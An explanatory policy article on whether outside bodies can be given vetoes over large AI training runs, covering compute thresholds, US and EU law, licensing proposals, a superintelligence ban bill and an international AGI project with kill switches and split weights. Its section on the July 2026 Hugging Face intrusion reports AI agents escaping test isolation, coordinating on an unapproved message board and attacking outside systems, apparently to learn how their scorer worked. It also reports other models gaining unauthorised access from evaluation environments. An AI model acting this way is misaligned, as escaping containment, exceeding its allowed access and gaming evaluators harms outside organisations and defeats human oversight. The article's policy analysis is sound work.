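# Independent vetoes over large AI training runs: whether they can be designed to work

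## What a veto over a training run is, and who has one today

A veto over an AI training run is an outside body's legal power to stop the computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. The developer may go ahead unless that body objects. In 2026, when AI systems carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, members of Congress proposed several powers of this kind and some stricter ones. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that many industry leaders saw a role for governments in supervising development. It remained unclear what that would mean in practice and how much oversight the companies would accept.

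As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union expressly gives an outside body the power to stop a training run. The European Commission comes closest. It has clear powers over the sale of finished models, but its power over their development is much less certain.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its output. The main stage has traditionally been pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text and other material. Developers then add stages such as fine-tuning on selected examples, or reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. All of these stages are part of the training run.

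*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations performed during training. Most are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on decimal numbers. In the paper's example, an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would take about a year to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer chips are faster, but no chip sustains its rated speed throughout a real run.

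Hardware on that scale is scarce and hard to hide. The chips sit in data centres that use a great deal of power, and people nearby notice them. American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in the 2026 midterm elections, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Governments also keep some record of who buys the chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records in which the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese customers. It also describes a long federal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, for suspected smuggling, so government records are incomplete. Companies that rent out computing power can also confirm how much a customer used without disclosing the customer's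 methods.

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a rule applies. Heim and Koessler recommend thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve closer study, because a developer can estimate the figure before a run begins, though compute is only a rough guide to danger. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that above this figure the law presumes a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that can significantly affect the EU market. An American executive order of 2023 used 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs grow from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold covers more runs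 every year.

The count also depends on which stages of training it includes. Heim and Koessler would count pre-training alone, because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute and many other firms repeat it on the same model. A recital of the AI Act instead counts the compute from everything done to enhance a model before deployment. The choice matters for a veto because improvements after pre-training could raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. Since they wrote, reinforcement learning has also come to use a large amount of compute.

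### Notification, veto, prior approval and prohibition

Four legal powers can place a public body between a developer and a large training run. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens to the run if the body says nothing.

| Power | If the body says nothing | If the body objects |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The run goes ahead | The run goes ahead, unless some other rule lets the body act |
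| Veto | The run goes ahead | The run stops |
| Prior approval | The run waits | The run does not start |
| Prohibition | The run stays illegal | The run stays illegal, and the body has no consent to give |

The AI Act includes a clear example of a notification rule. Under *Article 52* (European Commission online edition), a provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it does not have to wait for an answer before training.

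An American exporter that needs a licence to ship advanced chips to China cannot ship them until the Commerce Department grants it. One federal bill would also require prior approval for large training runs, in the form of a permit.

The leading American example of a prohibition is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Before the bill was introduced, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described it as a permanent ban on developing and deploying "artificial superintelligence", which the sponsors defined as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or are capable enough to dominate humans. The version that Crowell & Moring summarise would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

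The effect of silence matters most when the body is weak. A board with too few staff to read its files will let every run through if it has a veto, and will hold up every run if the law requires its approval. Deadline rules can blur this difference, however. If the developer automatically receives a permit after 60 days of silence, the body effectively has only a veto. A veto comes close to prior approval if the body can restart the review period whenever it likes.

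### Six choices in the design of a veto

A hypothetical case shows the decisions that anyone writing such a law must make. Suppose a company called Alder plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a statute has created a five-member Review Board.

The statute must first define what triggers a review. Here the trigger is a compute threshold of 10²⁶, so Alder must send the Board its plans before it starts training. If the trigger were a test result, such as a model's skill at breaking into computer networks, the Board would have nothing to examine until there was a model to test. The statute must also name who holds the veto. Here it is a board of five members with fixed terms, but it could have been a minister, a court or a committee of scientists. The Board may object only if Alder cannot show that it can protect the model from theft and keep it under control during training, and not on other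 grounds, such as the data centre's effect on electricity prices. If the Board does not respond within 45 days, Alder may proceed.

On day 40 the Board objects because too many of Alder's staff can copy the model. The law must also specify who can override a refusal and what happens after one. Under this statute, Alder can appeal to a court, but the run must wait in the meantime. Alder can also fix its plan and file again, and any data-centre operator that runs the job without clearance pays a fine. Alder cuts the number of staff with access and refiles, the Board does not object, and the run begins.

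Small changes to the statute would weaken the Board's veto. If the president could override a refusal with a letter, the Board's objection would only be advice. If the Board could refuse only on proof of an imminent catastrophe, it could not have objected to Alder's security plan.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, resembles that last variation. It would let the US Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, internal use or deployment of a frontier model, meaning one of the largest and most capable. Both the trigger and the ground for the order would be a finding by the Secretary that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", in the wording that Crowell & Moring quote. A developer that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties,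 according to WLRN. Developers would not ordinarily need permission, so this is a veto by the test of silence. The word "imminent" narrows it a good deal, because the Secretary could more easily make that finding about a model that had already behaved dangerously during training than about a run that was only planned.

### Where the decision can fall in a model's life

Before training, a reviewer can look at the planned amount of compute, the developer's security and the behaviour of earlier models, but cannot test the new model because it does not exist yet. A refusal at this point prevents more than a later one would, but the reviewer has less evidence on which to base it.

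During training, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and can test them. A law could set hold points at these checkpoints, where the run may not continue without the reviewing body's consent. The reviewer would have direct evidence about the model, but the developer would already have spent part of its money and have a partly trained model on its machines.

A developer can deploy a finished model internally, on its own code and research, long before any customer sees it. AP reported in December 2026 that frontier models were already writing their own internal code. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this period. The FRONTIER Act names internal use for this or a similar reason.

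Before release, the reviewer can examine the complete model and its safeguards. The number of users is still unknown, and it affects how much harm a failure could do. A refusal at this point can keep the model from the public, but the training is already done and the developer still has the model. Some proposals would apply even later, such as Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown once an AI system had caused certain catastrophic incidents.

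### Who can stop a run as of December 2026

#### The United States government

The 2023 executive order required developers to notify the federal government of planned or current work on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. It did not require them to wait for the government's consent. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*.

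His own order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed on 2 June. It instructs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency assigns that label based on advanced cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Contact may therefore begin during training, but the access period is tied to release, and the developer can decline all of it.

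Section 3(c) of Trump's AI executive order says "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing new models. This is weaker than what Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reported, which was that the order "explicitly forbids" a regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. Section 3 creates no power to impose these requirements, but the clause does not abolish any power an agency holds under another law, and section 5(a) expressly preserves those powers. An executive order also cannot prevent Congress from passing a licensing statute. An official who wanted to stop a training run would need a legal basis outside the order.

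The accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September 2026 does not create an independent veto. AP describes it as voluntary and centred on internal and external auditors. The FRONTIER Act remains a bill. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trahan was rewriting it and considering whether to proceed without Obernolte.

#### The European Commission

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cover any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a provider's duties begin at the start of pre-training. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it describes technical dialogue with companies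 as its first tool of choice. It can also demand information, evaluate models, require risk mitigation and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights (trained parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission's powers to intervene mostly concern whether a model is on the market. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request "mitigation measures" if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows interim measures before formal proceedings open, including an order that keeps a model off the market.

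The stronger argument is that these powers do not extend to training. No provision names the suspension of a run, and every specific restriction in these texts concerns the market. An interim measure also requires a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act, so the Commission could not use one against a dangerous run that complied with every duty. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A lawyer for the Commission could still argue that the powers cover training, because the duties begin with pre-training, Article 93 sets no list of mitigation measures, and the regulation gives market exclusion as one example of an interim measure, which leaves room for others. The Commission can probably take away the European revenue that a run was meant to earn, but that would do little to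 deter a developer with no plans to sell in Europe.

It is less clear whether the European Commission's powers cover models that a company uses only internally. A provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exemption for purely internal processes, but models with systemic risk do not qualify. A company that uses one of its largest models internally may therefore come under the Commission's powers before it has any outside customers.

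#### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is a disclosure law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that companies design their own risk-management practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. Reports of serious incidents also go to the state. The information may concern a model's development, but the arrangement does not let any California official refuse a training run or block a release.

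New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble SB 53, which Singer and colleagues describe as the inspiration for both states' frameworks. Both laws rely on disclosure and outside checking, and neither appears to give the state a veto over training. The New York law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

Congress may displace all three states' frontier laws. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the federal package would bring them under federal law. The original draft would have blocked state rules on how developers build models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the block. The version Trahan was preparing in November would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so a state could still go further and create its own veto.

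## Requiring permission before every large training run

The broadest form of outside control requires developers to get approval before every training run above a set size. Supporters argue that a model can do serious harm before its developer releases it, so a review at release comes too late.

### Why supporters would decide before training

Lennart Heim made an early version of this case in 2023, when he argued for pre-emptive authorisation of AI training. A developer would need permission before it had a model that anyone could steal or misuse. Heim's 2024 paper with Koessler recommended compute thresholds as a first filter, which offered a way to pick out the runs that deserve this attention.

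*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models in the United States, argues for a decision before training mainly because a trained model can be stolen. The model's weights amount to a single computer file, and anyone who copies it has the full model without paying for the training run, which by 2024 cost more than $100 million for the most capable models. The thief also avoids the monitoring and safeguards that a company applies to the version it sells. The file is worth stealing as soon as training ends, even if the company never releases the model.

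Theft of this kind is permanent, and a fine cannot recover a copied file. This is a good reason to prefer permission in advance to punishment afterwards. A regulator that inspects a company's security before the run can insist on improvements before there is anything to steal.

The same argument makes it hard for the regulator to decide how much security to require. *Certified Safe* cites work by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that current security was insufficient and that even large investments might not keep out the best-resourced states. If the regulator requires protection against those states, possibly no developer could qualify, and the permit system would become a ban. If it accepts less, it will approve some runs whose results a foreign intelligence service could steal.

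Supporters also worry about internal deployment, which a rule on release does not cover. If a developer needed permission to train a model, the regulator would at least know that the model existed and could attach conditions to its internal use.

Finally, a model may act outside the limits its developer has set. Supporters of stricter rules can now cite a large real-world example.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

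In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the agents first escaped an isolated environment and reached the internet. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four other publicly available services.

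In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined what the agents did. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

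OpenAI was slow to recognise its own part in this. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack during its own test, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The incident is strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders with no customer involved. A rule that applied only when OpenAI offered a model to the public would not have covered the test.

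The attack is weaker evidence for control over training. The agents were taking a cyber evaluation, in which a developer gives a model hacking tasks to measure its skill, so they already had the abilities that made the attack possible. A rule on how companies isolate their tests would have dealt with the failure more directly, and a regulator could enforce such a rule without any power over training. Refusing to let OpenAI train the models would also have prevented the attack, but nobody can know whether a reviewer with only a training plan to read would have refused. The other incidents that MeriTalk describes have the same limitation. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems from third-party evaluation environments, and a Meta model hacked another company after a test was mistakenly set up with internet access.

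But testing and training overlap. In reinforcement learning, a developer can place a model in an environment much like the one used for testing, give it tools and a task, and score the result. If the isolation fails, the model can reach the internet in the same way. After the intrusion, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, which suggests that it saw a connection (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The intrusion is therefore a good argument for an outside check on containment before a run starts, but a much weaker one for letting an official decide from a plan whether a model should exist.

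### A certification process borrowed from aviation

*Certified Safe* proposes a system of prior approval based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A new Federal AI Administration would review any planned run above a large compute threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the 2023 executive order. The proposal places this body inside the Department of Energy, although it would work equally well with another agency.

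Suppose Alder, the invented company with a planned run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, had to follow this process. It would first consult the agency while designing the model, as an aircraft maker does with the FAA. It would then apply for a Training Authorization. This document specifies the model's details, a timetable for the run and estimates of how the model's abilities will develop. It also includes verification of the safety and security measures agreed between the agency and the company. Alder could not start training until the agency granted the authorization, however long that took.

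The agency would monitor the run while it was under way. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating the model's abilities at checkpoints, to see how predictable and manageable its progress is. If a checkpoint was far more capable than Alder had forecast, the agency would know to trust Alder's other forecasts less.

During training, the two sides would also draw up a "certification basis", a list of the requirements the model must meet before Alder can legally deploy it. Alder would plan a set of experiments for each requirement. One requirement might be that the model gives beginners no real help in making a dangerous virus, and Alder might plan a trial comparing beginners who have the model with beginners who do not.

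After training, Alder would perform the experiments, and the agency would verify the results and compare them with the list. If the model met every requirement, the agency would issue a deployment card with the legal conditions of use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe after release. *Certified Safe* also calls for a regulator that can order a recall, as the FAA did in effect when it grounded all Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft in 2024.

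Under this sequence, Alder would commit its money to the run before it knew exactly what it had to prove to sell the model. The agency would write those requirements while a very expensive project was already under way, and the company would have a strong reason to press for requirements that its model could pass.

The comparison with other industries also supports approval before release better than approval before training. The FAA and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) processes that *Certified Safe* describes lead to permission to produce or sell a product. *Certified Safe* adds approval before training, mainly because of the risk of theft. It accepts that an early version of the system might cover only release, with approval for training added later, when models become more obvious targets for thieves. Some of the endorsements it quotes cover checks before deployment but not permission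 to train. In Senate testimony in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported risk assessments before deployment, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, wanted guarantees of security before deployment.

### The weaknesses that Certified Safe admits

*Certified Safe* names five major challenges. A company might deploy a model without permission, most easily inside its own offices. Regulators would struggle to write requirements that were complete and specific enough to test. Developers would need reliable experiments to show that a model met each requirement. A compute threshold might be a poor way to filter out safe models, and the process might slow American developers.

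To counter evasion, *Certified Safe* proposes better tracking of large amounts of computing power and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers matter because a company could also falsify its test results, which outsiders would find hard to detect. The paper concedes that enforcement remains difficult despite much past and current work on it.

The proposal mostly asks others to start the work on requirements and experiments. It says agencies, companies and researchers should improve their evaluation methods, and policymakers should begin defining the conditions under which a model is ready for use. It describes these tasks and compute tracking as urgent, because approval cannot work later unless they begin early. That position is fair, but it means the scheme depended in 2024 on methods that did not yet exist.

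The threshold could fail as algorithms improve. *Certified Safe* cites a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters that outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. If the agency lowered its threshold to keep up with such gains, it would have many more applications to read. That would undermine one of the proposal's main advantages, the small pool of applicants it relies on. The paper recommends research into better filters but does not propose one.

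Its answer on cost is more developed. The steps follow the order in which developers already work, so companies would not have to reorganise their projects. Small firms might receive subsidies, and the agency would need strong internal security so that companies could share trade secrets with it. Those who oppose licensing in principle consider the costs much more serious.

The two hardest problems, requirements and experiments, mainly affect the decision to release a model. The decision to authorise training depends partly on easier questions, such as who can copy the weights and whether the training computers can reach the internet. An agency could therefore judge security competently before it could certify a finished model as safe. The estimates of the model's future abilities are the doubtful part of the application, so a refusal based on them would be harder to defend.

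### ControlAI's licences for developers and data centres

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, proposes a system with a lower threshold and wider reach. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the US government's AI Safety Institute into an independent licensing agency. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. To get one, it would have to submit detailed plans for managing the risks of development and deployment, including procedures for shutting down a system that became too dangerous. The 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips that would take about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations would reach 10²⁵ in a little over five weeks.

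Cloud companies and data centres would need a separate compute licence if they operated above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is a measure of hardware speed, not the size of a training run. About 320 A100 chips would reach this threshold at their rated speed, as would a smaller number of newer chips. Licensed operators would have to track their hardware and, like banks, check who their customers are.

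The speed limit is very low compared with the limit for training. A data centre that ran at exactly 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations:

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years

A low limit makes sense if the aim is to stop evasion. A developer could otherwise divide a run among several small sites, and ten sites at the limit could together finish it in under four months if they could exchange data fast enough. But a few hundred chips is a modest cluster, so many operators with no interest in frontier AI would need a licence. The agency would, however, have a source of information other than the developer. *Certified Safe* identifies compute tracking as a task for research, while ControlAI would make it a legal duty.

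ControlAI's third licence would apply to anyone who builds an application on a licensed model. Applicants would state the application's purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic if the application closely resembled one that already had a licence and added no significant capabilities. The licence would also cover modifications to approved models, so a company could not train a modest model with permission and then improve it without further review.

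Some prohibitions would apply even to models below every threshold. AI systems would be barred from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping their designated environment (as OpenAI's agents did in July), and improving or developing other AI systems. Read literally, the last rule could outlaw work that leading companies already do, since frontier models were writing their own internal code by December 2026. ControlAI would also give an expert board the power to shut down dangerous models, so a licensed developer could still be ordered to stop.

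### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Its best-known provision would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. For AI systems short of superintelligence, the bill would first impose a pause and then a permission system.

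The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan at its announcement on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their press release of 23 September, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. A system that only equalled people would have met the first definition but not the second. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its performance on other tasks.

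The bill also identifies "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these traits, but the official summary, cited in Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), treats self-modification as a warning sign. The difference could matter a great deal, because today's models can already deceive people in some circumstances, and a strict ban on that trait could reach systems far short of superintelligence.

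#### The pause and its end

The pause would apply to advanced AI, which, according to Stan, the official summary defines as systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. The EU presumes systemic risk at the same threshold, but it lets a company keep training while meeting the resulting duties, whereas the US proposal would halt development immediately. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the secretary in charge of AI could redefine "advanced" as the technology develops.

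The halt would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so its length would depend on politics. Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department, or a president could by leaving its posts empty, without a vote to extend it. An administration that disliked the law could also try to end the halt early by writing weak rules.

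#### Permission to develop and permission to deploy

Press accounts differ on what would need permission after the pause. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an AP report in the Los Angeles Times, mentions federal approval only for deployment. Stan, who cites the bill's text and the official summary, reports that companies would need a departmental charter to build or sell advanced AI. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, likewise describes authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, with a separate approval before deployment.

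The fuller accounts are more convincing, and AP's account is consistent with them but leaves out the earlier stage. A company would need the government's permission to develop advanced AI at all, and each model would need approval again before release. The charter is a form of prior approval because a company that received no answer could not begin.

The charter would be granted to the company, however, not to a particular training run. Roll Call reports that companies would submit plans to the department before development and get final approval before public deployment. None of these accounts describes a chartered company waiting for an answer to each plan. The department's rules might require it to wait, as *Certified Safe* would, or they might treat the plan as a notification, in which case a chartered company might begin a new run without a separate decision. The department could still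 intervene later, since Tom's Guide reports that it could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or make them inoperative.

Wilkins reports that AI laboratories would have to open all their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, to the secretary so that the department could check whether they complied. Certain decision-makers within companies, and individuals acting on their own, could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. Employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation, any assets and intellectual property connected with the violation, and, in the most serious cases, its legal existence.

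#### Prospects after the November elections

When the sponsors introduced the bill, AP said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Some employees of leading AI companies supported it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Other advocates of regulation were more hesitant. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors to Roll Call but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

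The November elections improved the bill's prospects. Wilkins reported on 11 November that it was gaining support before the new Democratic majority took office, and that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was among those promoting it. Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda "on day one". It was still unclear whether moderate Democrats would agree.

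The bill remained in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A Democratic majority could then give it hearings and a vote. It would still need either the signature of President Trump, who has resisted calls for greater oversight, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

Casar renewed his call for the ban on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of possible legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei's proposals include mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. But Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A duty to assess the risks of a run is weaker than a duty to obtain permission, because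 a company can complete its assessment and then decide for itself whether to proceed.

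## Limiting the veto to a short list of decisions agreed in advance

Some supporters of outside control want it to cover much less than a licensing system would. The developer, or the state that leads a joint project, would run the work day to day. Outsiders could block only the few steps listed in the founding agreement, and in some versions only for reasons stated there.

### The case for a short list

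The main argument for a short list is that a government with a large lead in AI is unlikely to give other countries a say over everything it builds, but might give them a say over a handful of decisions. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, applies this argument to a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people do. Forethought expects that influence over a small number of decisions would give other countries most of the benefits of an international project. The United States would decide everything else, which would make it more likely to join and leave fewer decisions for a committee to delay.

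A short list should also speed up decisions. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, describes a trade-off in which stricter voting rules slow decisions, because more states must agree, but make it harder for a majority to exploit the rest. A short list lets a project reserve its strict rule for the decisions where exploitation would do the most damage. The International Monetary Fund does roughly this, requiring 70% of votes for investment decisions and 85% for amendments and changes to members' quotas. Only the United States has enough votes to block the 85% decisions alone.

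Supporters also consider a narrow power harder to abuse. A licensing agency with a broad remit could delay a run for reasons unrelated to safety, or ask for favours in return for its consent. A body that can object to only two or three steps has fewer chances to do this. But a short list gives limited protection if members may object for any reason. Written grounds for objecting add more protection, because a court or arbitrator can check an objection against them.

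### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher Will MacAskill set out a detailed plan of this kind in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He modelled it on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise do. MacAskill accepts that this would speed up AI development, but he wants the project to be far enough ahead of its rivals to stop and start when it needs to.

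The nine founding members would include the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because they supply essential parts of the semiconductor industry. Members would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries "in good standing", which must refrain from unapproved frontier training, would share another 10%. Non-founding members could buy the remaining 23%.

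A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. A major decision would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). This is a form of prior approval, because a listed decision cannot go ahead until enough members vote for it. Members can therefore "veto" it simply by not voting.

If all the equity carries votes, the United States is 14.7 percentage points short of the two thirds needed to pass a major decision. The other members together have only 48%, so they cannot pass one without the United States either. The nine founders together have 67%, which is just enough. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares, losing any one of them would reduce the total to 65.1%, and the United States would need votes from non-founding countries.

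Counting founders gives small countries much more power than their equity does. Any four founders can block a major decision, although four equal shares would be only 7.5% of the votes. The four semiconductor countries could therefore stop something that every Five Eyes member wanted. Posner's *Voting rules in international organizations* describes precedents for this kind of double test, in bodies that combine supermajorities with weighted votes, vetoes or separate chambers.

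The draft treaty in the appendix of MacAskill's proposal leaves out the founder test and requires only two thirds of the vote share for a major decision. This could give the United States complete control, because companies can buy some of the 23% but cannot vote. The 10% reserved for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and some of those countries would not be members.

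| Equity that carries votes | Voting equity | US share of votes | Can the US pass a major decision alone under the appendix's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100% | 52.0% | No |
| All except the reserved 10% | 90% | 57.8% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders' equity only | 67% | 77.6% | Yes |

The United States reaches two thirds of the votes once voting equity falls to 78% of the total. That could happen at the start, because the project would sell the 23% in stages and nobody can vote unsold equity. MacAskill may have shortened the rule for a plain-English draft, but an actual treaty would need the founder test to constrain the United States reliably.

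### Whether the list includes training

The main proposal gives three examples of major decisions: the aims that developers build into the AI, the release of model weights, and deployment. A longer list in the appendix adds the choice of AI company, the transfer of intellectual property to private firms, the exclusion of would-be members, the standing of non-members, treaty amendments, and enforcement. Neither list includes the start of a training run.

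The United States could therefore begin the project's largest run with only its own votes. Other members could block the project from deploying the finished model, but the model would already exist. It is unclear whether "deployment" includes the project's internal use of a model for research. If it does not, the other founders might have no vote until after the model had helped to build its successor.

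Under the draft treaty, members may train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only with the organisation's approval and with oversight to verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Alder's hypothetical run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would not need approval. Approval of runs above the threshold is not on the list of major decisions, so a simple majority would decide. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could therefore approve its own runs and refuse those of all other members.

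One clause could still bring the project's own training under joint control. The draft requires a supermajority to agree a "responsible scaling policy", a document that sets the safeguards a developer must have before it builds or uses more capable models. The smaller members could insist that the policy forbid any run at a new scale until earlier models had passed certain tests. But the draft does not specify whether training may begin before members agree the policy, or whether the United States could later change it by simple majority. Adding "start a run above a stated size" to the major decisions would be simpler, but the United States would give up more control than MacAskill thinks it needs to.

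### What kill switches and divided weights add

MacAskill also wants physical safeguards, mainly in case the United States takes over the data centres once the project has built AGI. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

These switches could matter more than the votes, but the proposal does not specify whether one founder could use them alone. If so, New Zealand could halt a run that the other eight supported, and the formal list would hardly limit its power. If several founders had to act together, the switches would work more like a second vote that covers training, which the treaty's list does not.

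Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which reproduces the proposal with its notes, concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy them if others broke the agreement. This is a weaker check, because a run could continue if the remaining chips were enough for it. The founder would also lose expensive hardware, so it would probably destroy its chips only in an extreme case.

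The second safeguard protects the model itself. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. One possible method is Shamir's secret sharing. In practice the project could lock the weights with a secret number, *k*, and hide that number in a formula whose other coefficients are random:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

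The first founder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on. The formula has six unknowns, so any six founders can combine their values and calculate *k*. Five founders learn nothing about *k*, because their values are consistent with every possible *k*.

This would turn the founder test into a technical barrier, since four founders could keep the model locked by withholding their values. It would not match the voting rule exactly, because six founders could unlock the model without the United States but could never win a major vote without it. The United States would therefore have another reason to object.

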